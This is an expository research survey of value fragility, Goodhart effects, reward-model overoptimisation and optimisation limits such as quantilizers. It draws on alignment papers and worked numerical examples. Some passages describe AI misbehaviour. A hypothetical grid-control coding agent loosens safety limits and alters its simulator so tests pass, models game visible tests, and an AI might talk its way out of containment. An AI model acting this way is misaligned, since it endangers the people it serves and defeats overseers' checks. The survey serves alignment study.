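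½ · (λ₁δ₁² + λ₂δ₂² + …)

where each λ measures how sharply value falls as the world moves away from the ideal on that feature. With a shift of 0.1, the loss is 0.005 if λ is 1 and 0.5 if λ is 100. In this model most small errors cost very little, though a few could be serious.

The formula works only if the AI's favourite world is close to the human one. Extremal Goodhart gives a reason to think it might not be. In the railway example, one wrong number moved a crash to the top of the agent's ranking, and a crash is a completely different outcome from both trains running straight. Much of the dispute between Grace and Yudkowsky is about whether realistic training errors shift an AI's favourite world a little or replace it with a distant one. The learned face example supports the first possibility, and the noisy images support the second.

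### If slight differences are ruinous, what about other people?

The extremal Goodhart argument applies to people as well as machines, because it starts with two agents whose values differ slightly, and any two people fit that description. Carlsmith uses this to test the argument. Yudkowsky thinks that a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of happy people living in a simulation with no contact with reality, would have lost almost everything of value. Some of Carlsmith's friends would welcome such a future. If they still felt that way after reflection, the argument would seem to place them in the same category as the paperclip maximiser.

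He also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups have much in common, often including how they think. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it makes no difference which line you take. Beyond that stretch, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. Moral theories likewise agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, because people developed all of them to fit familiar cases, but give very different answers about how to arrange a universe.

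Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that people should distrust their future selves, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and says Yudkowsky doesn't either, but he argues that anyone who accepts the reasoning about AI has to explain where it stops applying.

A defender could accept the conclusion. Perhaps no human is safe with unlimited power over the future, and many people who have never thought about AI would agree. But the argument also implies that the future another person would choose is worth about as little to you as a universe of paperclips, which is much harder to believe.

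A defender of the argument could also say that people would agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. A defender could instead point to what people share, including their bodies, genes and ways of learning from one another. That seems a reasonable place to draw a line. But if human differences are small enough to avoid disaster under extreme optimisation, error tolerance is greater than zero, and the defender has to show that a trained AI would differ from us by more than we differ from each other.

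The economist Robin Hanson applies the same test to future generations. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As he reads them, they argue that knowing how training or natural selection shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want once it becomes far more powerful, and that what it wants will probably be worthless to us and fatal for us. Hanson objects that this argument would condemn any descendants who change, including human ones. Some people reply that AI will change faster, or that human desires are harder to reshape. He answers that culture already changes human values quickly and that people are very malleable. He may be right about culture, but his objection also requires human descendants to change about as much as AI differs from people, which is far from obvious.

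Sceptics can use the same comparison to argue the opposite. Carlsmith expects that a great many people, given complete power and time to reflect, would produce something far better than paperclips. If he is right, differences in values as large as those between people do not destroy nearly all value, and the strictest version of value fragility is false. But his view rests mostly on intuition. Nobody has lived under a person who could rearrange all the matter within reach, and people get along with neighbours who have different values partly because courts, rivals and limited resources keep anyone from gaining that much power.

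Carlsmith therefore thinks the danger may have as much to do with the balance of power as with values. People have never required one another to have exactly the right values, because they have avoided giving any one person complete control. They could tolerate imperfect AI in the same way, but only while power remains divided and some of it belongs to people or to systems that care about them. People would be no better off if a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser divided the world between them than if one of them controlled it all.

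## What do mathematical models prove about small errors?

Several researchers have tried to turn the informal argument into theorems. They describe a simplified world, specify how an AI's goal differs from human values, and work out what happens when the AI optimises hard. The theorems show what follows from their assumptions, but not whether those assumptions resemble real training. "Small error" also means something different in almost every model.

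### Omitting part of what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models the world as a list of attributes. People always want more of every attribute, but the AI's goal covers only some. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so beyond some point the AI can increase one only by reducing another.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes, which are advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and limits on users' attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The best possible result is 5 for each attribute, a total of 20.

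Suppose the system starts with revenue at 2, engagement at 4, diversity at 5 and well-being at 6, for a total of 17. No attribute can fall below zero. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise their sum. If it uses up the spare capacity first, the total of all four attributes climbs to about 19.8. After that, it can raise revenue and engagement only by cutting diversity and well-being. It stops when both of those reach zero and the total is about 14.1, below the initial 17.

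If any well-being were left, the system could raise its score by cutting it slightly and using the freed resources to increase revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this reasoning to prove in general that if the optimisation converges, every attribute left out of the score ends at its lowest possible value.

The lowest possible value might not be very bad. Unlimited loss requires two more conditions. One is compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any one direction is either infeasible or undesirable. The other is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, given compactness, the AI will end up below any chosen level of value, however low, if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor for that level. They also prove that without compactness, this guarantee no longer covers every proxy.

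An example from the philosopher Sven Neth shows where the loss comes from. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, considers a world with two attributes, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). Its true value is x + y, and the resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

In the best outcome, happiness and beauty are both about 3.3, for a total of 6.6. If an AI maximises happiness alone and beauty can't fall below 0, happiness reaches about 4.25, and so does the total. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises only to 4.32 and the total is −5.7. If it can fall to −100, happiness is still about 4.32 and the total is −95.7. The AI gives up 100 units of beauty to gain less than a tenth of a unit of happiness because its goal doesn't include beauty.

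Diminishing returns make this kind of loss more likely. When value and cost are both sums over the attributes, compactness holds if the value gained per unit of resources falls towards zero as an attribute grows, provided that the resources needed for each further unit of an attribute never approach zero. That is a fairly natural assumption about many of the things people want.

The assumption that every attribute competes for resources is more doubtful. In the recommender example, cutting well-being always frees something the system can spend on revenue. But if unhappy users left the site, cutting well-being would reduce revenue, and a system that maximized only revenue would have a reason to protect it. The theorem therefore applies best to things that people value but that are of no use to the AI.

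### Neth's objections

Neth accepts that omitted attributes end at their floor but thinks the other two conditions poorly explain when this is harmful. Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 2, for a total of 4, and neither can fall below 0. Maximising happiness alone raises the total to 4.25. Compactness holds and the AI ignores beauty completely, yet people end up slightly better off, because beauty reaches its floor before its decline outweighs the gain in happiness.

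Compactness also excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit. Neth rescales the total in his example so that it always lies between 0 and 1, without changing the ranking of outcomes. The AI makes the same bad choice, but compactness no longer holds. So the condition rules out the reasonable view that there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though optimising a proxy can be harmful if that view is correct.

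He proposes two replacements. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if the best achievable outcome has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. In that case, an AI that fully optimises the proxy will miss the best outcome. The second, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and any outcome with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today. In that case, the AI will eventually leave people worse off than they started. Actual Balance holds when both attributes start at 3, where the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but not when both start at 2.

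Actual Balance is easy to accept for anything that people care about a great deal. It is also close to the conclusion Neth wants, so most of what the argument adds comes from the theorem about floors. That theorem applies only to the long run and gives no estimate of how quickly the decline comes. Neth notes that calculating one would require further assumptions about how the optimisation proceeds.

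Neth's most important criticism for the precision question is about which errors the model covers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study what he calls subset proxies, which leave out some attributes. A proxy could instead include every attribute but weigh them wrongly, or track something that people don't care about but that usually accompanies what they do. Neth shows that the theorem about floors extends to some proxies of this last kind. But the theorem does not cover an AI that cares about everything people care about in slightly wrong proportions, the case that Grace found hard to imagine as a catastrophe.

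The theorem also assumes that the goal never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by replacing the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most at the margin. Value then rises at every step, as long as the AI changes the world slowly compared with those intervals and does not waste resources. If the AI might waste resources, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately, since it could destroy a large amount of something valuable for a tiny gain. Neth replies that choosing the right attributes each time requires measuring all of them, and people use proxies because they can't.

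### A few wrong scores

Cross and colleagues ask whether an AI's values could still be disastrous if developers had a way of guaranteeing that they were close to human values. They call an AI's values catastrophic if, as its optimisation power grows without limit, the expected value to humans falls to that of the worst available state, whatever the starting probabilities and whatever method of optimisation the AI uses.

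In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, which humans and the AI both score from 0 to 1. The guarantee limits the share of states that the two score differently. If there are |X| states and humans consider none of them perfect, catastrophic values can pass exactly when the permitted share is at least

1 / |X|

The proof gives the AI the human scores for every state except the worst one, whose score it raises to 1. This is now the AI's favourite state, so a powerful enough AI will bring it about. Only one score is wrong, so a stricter guarantee would permit no wrong scores.

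The railway junction from the start of the report has four states, so a guarantee that permits errors in a quarter of them is too weak to exclude the agent that wrongly ranks the crash highest. If the four settings start out equally likely, the formula given earlier yields these expected values for humans:

| Optimisation power | With the flawed scores | With the correct scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
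| 1 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

At a power of 1, the outcome with the flawed agent is almost the same as with no agent. At a power of 10, the flawed agent roughly halves the value of the outcome, while an agent with the correct scores comes close to the best outcome.

Larger railways need far stricter guarantees. A yard with 20 switches has 2^20 settings, or 1,048,576, and a catastrophic agent can satisfy a guarantee that permits even one wrong score. The flaw would also be harder to notice. Suppose the agent scores one disastrous setting at 1.0 and all the others at 0.9. It brings about the disaster roughly three times in a million at a power of 10, but more than 99% of the time at a power of 200.

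The result allows more errors if humans consider some states perfect. The scale stops at 1, so an AI can't score a disaster above a perfect state that it scores correctly. To be catastrophic in this strict sense, it must underrate every perfect state and overrate the worst state. If a tenth of all states were perfect, it would have to be wrong about more than a tenth of all states. This holds as long as humans give at least three different scores.

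Even then, the threshold does not separate safe values from unsafe ones. An AI could correctly give the only perfect state a 1 but wrongly give the worst state a 1 too. If the two states started out equally likely, an extremely powerful agent following the railway formula would end up in the worst state about half the time. Cross and colleagues would not call its values catastrophic, because an agent that optimised in another way might choose the perfect state, but they acknowledge that values outside their definition can still lead to poor outcomes.

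### Few errors or small errors?

In this model, an error is small if it affects few states. The error in any one state can be as large as the scale allows, and in the railway example it moves the crash from the bottom of the scale to the top.

An AI that scores every state slightly wrong can be much safer than one that scores every state correctly except a single disaster. Suppose the AI's score for every state is within some amount a of the human score. The AI can overrate its favourite state by at most a and underrate the best state by at most a, so its favourite is worth at most 2a less than the best. If every score at the junction were off by less than 0.1, the agent would still rank both trains running straight above everything else.

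This seems to me the most useful distinction in the dispute, but it helps developers only if they can show that the errors are small in every state the AI might bring about.

 Tests on a sample of states can't establish that, as the next model makes clear.

### Worlds that vary continuously

Cross and colleagues also consider a world described by n quantities, each between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Here they use a more realistic guarantee, which requires that if developers sample states at random, the chance that the AI's score differs from the human score by more than a tolerance α is less than β. They prove that however small α and β are, and whatever humans value, some catastrophic set of values meets this guarantee.

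The proof starts with the human scores and adds a spike at the worst state that raises the AI's score steeply to 1. It then adds a second spike, pointing down to 0 at another state, and trims the highest and lowest scores, so that the AI gives its highest score to the worst state alone. Narrower spikes are harder to find by sampling, and they can always be made narrow enough for the AI to pass the test. Testing the exact worst state every time would rule out a spike there, but not one at a state almost as bad.

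Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this needle-thin spike is "not particularly natural", but sampling can also miss a wide error if the world has many dimensions. A region that covers half the range of each of 20 quantities makes up less than a millionth of the whole space. With 100 quantities, it makes up less than one part in 10^30.

The theorem also allows the AI's scores to change as steeply as the spike requires. If training limited the steepness, a strict enough test would exclude such values. In a world with many dimensions, though, that test could require more samples than anyone could ever take.

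### Every value present, but with the wrong weights

Their remaining model covers the kind of proxy that Neth found missing. In this model, the AI cares about every attribute that humans care about and always wants more of each, but it may trade them off differently. For example, a restaurant's AI might care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but be too willing to give up one for the other.

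The answer depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where increasing one attribute means reducing another. An AI that values more of every attribute will end up on this frontier. Cross and colleagues prove that some such AI can reduce human value to a given level if and only if the frontier contains an outcome that bad. In the restaurant example, the frontier includes serving as many meals as possible regardless of satisfaction, and some AI that values both meals and satisfaction would choose that outcome.

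In Neth's example, where neither happiness nor beauty can fall below 0, the worst points on the frontier are worth about 4.25. No AI that wants more of both can do worse than that once it has fully optimised. Reaching the worst possible state requires an unusually shaped set of options, which Cross and colleagues call possible but "not terribly natural".

The theorem covers errors of any size in the weights, not small errors specifically. In Neth's example, losses grow gradually with the error, and only severe errors cause large losses. If the AI weights happiness correctly but gives beauty 90% of its correct weight, the total falls less than 0.1% below the best possible 6.64. The total is 6.47 if beauty gets half its correct weight and 5.05 if it gets a tenth.

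More generally, if the attributes stay within a limited range, a slightly wrong weight changes every state's score only slightly, so the 2a bound from earlier applies. The bound weakens as the range grows. Still, these models somewhat support Grace's suspicion that getting the balance between values slightly wrong is much less dangerous than leaving one out.

### Mistaking means for ends

Mathematicians devised the errors described so far in order to prove a point. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study an error that training could plausibly produce. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An assistant that learns from her choices could wrongly conclude that she wants vegetables for their own sake.

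In their model, each state has a reward, which is how much people want it for itself, and a value, which reflects the rewards they can expect from there onwards. An AI conflates the two to degree β if its learned reward is equivalent to

(1 − β) · reward + β · value

Their example has three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward M. At each step in the waiting state, the AI has a small chance ε of reaching the stepping stone. From there it can either stay or go straight to the goal, which returns it to the waiting state.

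Suppose M is 1,001 and ε is 1%. An AI that keeps going round earns an average of about 9.8 per step. One that stays on the stepping stone earns −1, the worst possible average. But the stepping stone has a very high value because the goal is one step away, so even slight conflation rewards the AI for staying there. Staying becomes the AI's best policy once β passes about 1.1%.

Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, the AI will choose the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough. But when M and ε are fixed, a small amount of conflation can be harmless. In the case just described, conflation of 1% does no harm. With a goal worth a million and an average wait of 10,000 steps, the threshold for harm falls to about 0.01%.

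A method may also conflate reward with value to a large degree. In a common method of learning from human choices, developers show people pairs of short sequences of events and assume that people prefer the one with more reward. But people may also consider where each sequence leads. If they do, and they compare single steps, then with unlimited data the method learns the value instead of the reward. With longer sequences, it learns a mixture of the two.

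There is some experimental evidence of this. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, using a reward learned from people. The agent had to climb along a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely, apparently because its learned reward was high there.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the real goal is hard to revisit and an undesirable stepping stone is easy to revisit, but they have not proved this. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict to fit real systems exactly. Still, the result is stronger evidence about training than the spike construction is, because it includes an explanation of how the error would arise.

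### How bad does an outcome have to be?

The worst available policy is an odd standard for a catastrophe. In the three-state example, the worst policy earns −1 per step and doing nothing earns 0, a difference that could represent a disaster or a minor waste of money. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, by the same three researchers, addresses this by replacing the best and worst cases with the baseline and orthogonal values introduced earlier. Marklund and colleagues reject the worst case because it is what a capable and malicious agent would aim for. People who cut down a rainforest do terrible harm to its animals, but less than if they had set out to torture them. The usual worry about AI is likewise that it will pursue something other than what people want, not the opposite of what they want.

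They call a result V catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value)

A result that is catastrophic to degree 0 is no better than if nobody had deployed the AI, and one that is catastrophic to degree 1 is no better than a course of events unrelated to human preferences. If the baseline is 60 and the orthogonal value is 0, as before, a result of 58 is catastrophic to degree 0.03 and a result of 5 to degree 0.92.

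To define "unrelated to human preferences", Marklund and colleagues use the probability distribution over courses of events that has the shortest computer program, among those that don't depend on what people want. They illustrate this with Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. A short program could fill every cell at random or leave them all empty. Either would destroy the city, which would be a catastrophe for the player. But neither would produce the city the player would most hate, such as one where every building looks like a giant spider, because describing that city would take a longer program.

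In a smaller example on a 48-by-48 grid, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. Just over half of the baseline comes from the good position that people have already reached, and the rest from the further progress they would make without the AI. An AI that brings the total to 0 therefore cancels both.

A randomly chosen setting at the railway junction is worth 0.50 on average, so an agent that produces 0.26 does worse than one with no connection to human preferences. This is because Cross and colleagues' proof assumes that the error falls on the worst state. If the agent instead raised the score of one randomly chosen setting to 1.0, then at very high power it would bring about that setting, and the average result would be 0.50. This is still a large loss if a human signaller would have achieved 0.9, but it is the kind that indifference causes. An error on a random setting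 needs much less explaining than one that happens to fall on the state people fear most.

### From possible to probable

The theorems of Cross and colleagues are existence results. They show that a catastrophic set of values could pass a given test, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that under a strict test the most natural proxies would be well aligned.

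Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger result, which covers every proxy that omits an attribute, but they assume the omission rather than estimate its likelihood. The result about means and ends holds for every AI with enough conflation, but only in one small world. None of these theorems establishes how likely training is to produce a catastrophic proxy.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) gives the name Extinction-level Goodhart's Law to a much bolder claim, that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. To establish this, an argument would have to show that safe goals are rare and that training does not favour them, since the existence of some dangerous goals is not enough.

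A simplicity prior is one natural way to supply the missing probabilities. There is evidence that machine learning tends to find simple functions, so one could assume that each possible set of values becomes half as likely for every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. An AI with human values except for a strange spike would then seem less likely than one with human values alone, since the spike requires extra code.

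However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. A particular catastrophic set of values would be very likely in a language designed to include it as a single built-in command, but could be extremely unlikely in another language. Changing languages alters the length of every program by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits changes a probability by a factor of about a million. Cross and colleagues conclude that a useful estimate would require an assumption about which language corresponds to a real training process.

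Even if we assume an ordinary description language, it is unclear how likely catastrophic values are. Marklund and colleagues make a similar assumption about Minecraft, dismissing as pathological any language that makes the best possible city the easiest to describe. But in an ordinary language, a program that already computes human values needs only a short addition to compute "human values, except that the worst state scores 1". Human values are also probably complicated, so a preference for simplicity could favour an AI that leaves some of them out, which is the error that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found so harmful.

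Regardless of these probabilities, Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit how hard an AI optimises, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best one.

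## Does the margin for error shrink as capability grows?

Greater capability could lower the error tolerance, t, because a stronger optimiser exploits any flaw in its goals more fully, as the railway agent did. It could also lower d, the distance between an AI's goals and human ones, because a more capable model is better at inferring what people mean. The margin for error is t − d, so it shrinks only if t falls faster than d.

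### How much information a safe goal needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a capable enough agent with a fixed consequentialist goal tends to do worse than no AI at all. In the paper's model, a designer gives the agent a proxy for the designer's preferences over outcomes. The agent learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy that scores highest on the proxy.

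A catastrophe here is any result below a threshold between two reference points, which resemble the baseline and orthogonal values from the previous section. The first, contemporary value, is the most an agent could achieve while knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot run by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second, primordial value, is what a fully informed agent would achieve by optimising a goal unrelated to the designer's.

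Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that the proxy must carry for the agent to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) · D

Here D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome. The first safe outcome on the proxy's list may be infeasible, so the list needs more than one. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being feasible, the list needs about a million safe outcomes.

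Their example is a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid and aims for few outages and good results in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would not manage this. The designer could rule out this trick, but there are too many others to list.

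The theorem's demands depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the primordial value, with an allowance for its spread, is 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits, and with p at one in a million the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes of data, but it would take millions of human judgements to supply, since a choice between two options gives at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive totals by supposing that a single safe outcome might take terabytes to specify.

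The theorem also assumes that an agent can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another, so an agent that learned that one burning city was bad would know nothing about the next. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups and assuming that the agent generalises perfectly within a group but not at all between groups, though real learners do both. Marklund and colleagues argue that similar outcomes tend to be feasible or infeasible together, which leaves p as small as before. But if a group contained a million outcomes whose feasibility varied independently, the chance that at least one was feasible would be 63%, and the millionfold multiplier would drop below 2.

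The result also holds only if the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment and the agent optimises that proxy fully. Developers often stop training early and release a model with frozen parameters. Such a model may not be optimising any goal, and Marklund and colleagues leave its safety to future work.

They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on how much information a proxy can carry, an agent can beat the contemporary value by optimising some proxy within that limit gently enough. This holds provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. Developers cannot learn from the law how gently to optimise, and the proxy they have may not be one that works.

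### A peak in the middle

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens between gentle and extreme optimisation. They studied reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, and used the labels to train and test smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

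They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. The researchers measured optimisation by KL divergence, which is how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from the original model's. If s is the square root of that divergence, the gold reward R follows

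best-of-n: R = s(α − βs)

reinforcement learning: R = s(α − β log s)

where α and β are constants fitted to the measurements. In both cases the gold reward rises, peaks and then falls, even as the proxy's score keeps rising. The formulas put the best-of-n peak halfway to the value of s at which the whole gain has disappeared, and the reinforcement learning peak about 37% of the way there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

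*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Gao and colleagues did predict part of the curve. They chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit in a later test up to n = 60,000. But fitting it required gold scores, which nobody has for human values as a whole. They also warn that their laws may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

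Training a new reward model on fresh feedback delays the fall. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds add βs log k to the final reward, so going from 10 rounds to 100 adds only as much as going from 1 to 10. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

### Rare but enormous errors

Whether the true reward falls depends on the kind of error in the proxy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as the true reward plus an error. An answer can score extremely well because it is excellent or because the proxy badly overrates it, and hard optimisation favours whichever is more common. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for personal wealth, and light-tailed otherwise.

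Kwa and colleagues prove that harder optimisation can raise the true value without limit if the true value is unbounded and both it and the error are light-tailed and independent of each other. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can reach any proxy score while being no more useful than the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although it means losing the benefit of the training rather than losing control of the world.

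Heavy tails also defeat the common safeguard of penalising KL divergence to keep the model close to its original behaviour during training. Suppose the original model's chance of writing an answer that the proxy overrates by more than t points is 1/t², so the chance of an overrating above 10,000 points is one in 100 million. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds at least 10 points to the average score but only about 0.01 units of divergence, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two ordinary answers.

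Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, but the reassuring theorem also assumes that error is independent of true value, and the researchers think real reward models violate that assumption. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption and gives an example where the largest errors occur when the true value is low. In that example, optimisation drives the true value towards zero while the error grows without limit.

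Even light tails can cause trouble. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers problems with right and wrong answers, where the proxy's scores for each follow a bell curve. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls, because the very highest scores go to wrong answers. The turning point is roughly

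n* = exp(gap² / (2 · excess²))

where the gap is the difference between the two averages and the excess is how much larger the standard deviation is for wrong answers. With a gap of 1 and an excess of 0.5, accuracy turns down after about 7 samples. With an excess of 0.25, it takes about 3,000. A modest improvement in the proxy can therefore make far more optimisation safe.

### Does accuracy keep up with pressure?

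Scale gives a model more power to exploit a proxy, but it also helps developers build a better proxy. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models led to a higher peak in gold reward, and that β fell smoothly as the reward models grew. Using a larger language model did not increase exploitation of the proxy. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. That is mildly encouraging, though they compared only two sizes of language model, both small by current standards.

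More human feedback helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted divergence. Making full use of a larger K therefore takes exponentially more data. Going from K = 5 to K = 10 requires about 150 times as many comparisons and raises the limit by only about 40%. For best-of-n this is less alarming than it sounds, because K grows only with the logarithm of n. The data has to grow somewhere between in proportion to n and in proportion to its square.

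They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward followed √(log M) closely, although plain log M fitted almost as well. In their theory, extra optimisation stops helping but does no harm if the proxy's score equals the true reward expected from the data. The fall that Gao found can therefore be avoided, but only with a proxy whose scores properly account for uncertainty about unfamiliar answers.

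*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that overoptimisation comes mainly from a reward model's errors about the highest-quality answers. A reward model with such errors can seem acceptable under light optimisation and then fail badly as optimisation increases, even if it scores ordinary answers accurately. One that ranks excellent answers correctly can guide training well even if it is inaccurate about poor ones.

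*SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests of whether the software really works. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, and the gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models, but never zero. In this setting, a better grasp of the task outweighed any greater skill at gaming the tests. But the visible tests were so easy that they barely separated the models, so the result is little evidence of what happens when stronger models also optimize the proxy much harder.

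The evidence so far suggests that accuracy can keep pace when developers invest in it, at least on tasks where someone can check the result. That evidence is weaker for goals, because a model may understand what people want and still pursue the proxy, in which case its understanding doesn't reduce d.

### Limiting the pressure

Developers could instead limit how hard the AI optimises. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer for this purpose in 2016. It starts with a base policy, such as the range of things a careful person might do. The agent ranks the options by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, as *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) formally defines it.

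No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. So for any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody has thought of,

expected cost ≤ (1/q) · expected cost of the base policy

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the best 1% of options, and its expected harm is at most 100 times the base policy's. If the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000.

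This bound does not depend on how capable the agent is or how wrong its proxy is. It also applies to the case where the KL penalty failed, in which training raised the probability of an answer from one in 100 million to one in a thousand. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that probability to at most one in a million. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related result for an agent that sees false rewards in some states. Suppose 1,000 states appear to give a reward of at least 0.9, but 50 of them actually give none. An agent that maximises the observed reward could get stuck in one of the 50, while an agent that chooses at random among the 1,000 receives at least 0.855 on average.

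Quantilizers need a base policy that people can trust, which is difficult to find. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also warns that lowering q will seem to improve performance while raising the risk, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. A quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers too. The bound can also weaken quickly over repeated choices. Two separate decisions with q = 0.01 can make a bad sequence 10,000 times as likely as under the base policy, so the agent would have to quantilize over whole plans.

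The limit also makes the quantilizer less useful, because it applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. If people following the base policy would find a cure for a disease one time in a billion, the quantilizer would find it at most one time in 10 million.

### A dam or a set of layers?

One way to picture alignment is as a dam holding back the AI's power. On this view, a method that works at one level of capability fails at a higher one, because the AI finds any flaw in it. Combining imperfect methods also achieves little, because an AI that can exploit gaps in its goals can probably also talk its way out of a system that lets it communicate only by text.

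The alternative is to use imperfect methods to carry alignment safely from each system to a slightly more capable one. A method that helps with one step may help with the next, and two methods that would each fail alone may succeed together because they cover different cases.

Adding a second safeguard helps less when the two safeguards' failures have a common cause. If each fails one time in ten, independently, both fail together one time in a hundred. If the same thing defeats both, they fail together one time in ten. An AI that is trying to get around its safeguards is such a common cause, so the dam picture fits that AI well, but it fits much less well when the errors are accidents. The weakness of the stepwise approach is that small risks add up. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, independently, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time.

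### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that as AI becomes more capable it can do more harm, so society will accept a smaller chance of catastrophe, and the permitted error rate will approach zero. Yao also argues that finding a system that meets this standard, or checking that one does, is practically impossible.

The argument relies most on worst-case verification, the assumption that a system counts as safe only if someone has proved that no possible input leads to catastrophic harm. Yao shows that deciding whether a system has no such input is coNP-complete. One harmful input refutes a claim of safety, but no known method can quickly confirm the claim for every safe system.

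Yao defends the assumption by arguing that a powerful misaligned AI would search for the rare cases where its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to worry about the worst input to a given system, but the theorem is about the worst system. Its proof builds a policy out of a logical formula, so checking the policy is as hard as checking the formula. Developers could instead favour systems that are easier to check. A system can also be safe even if no one can prove it.

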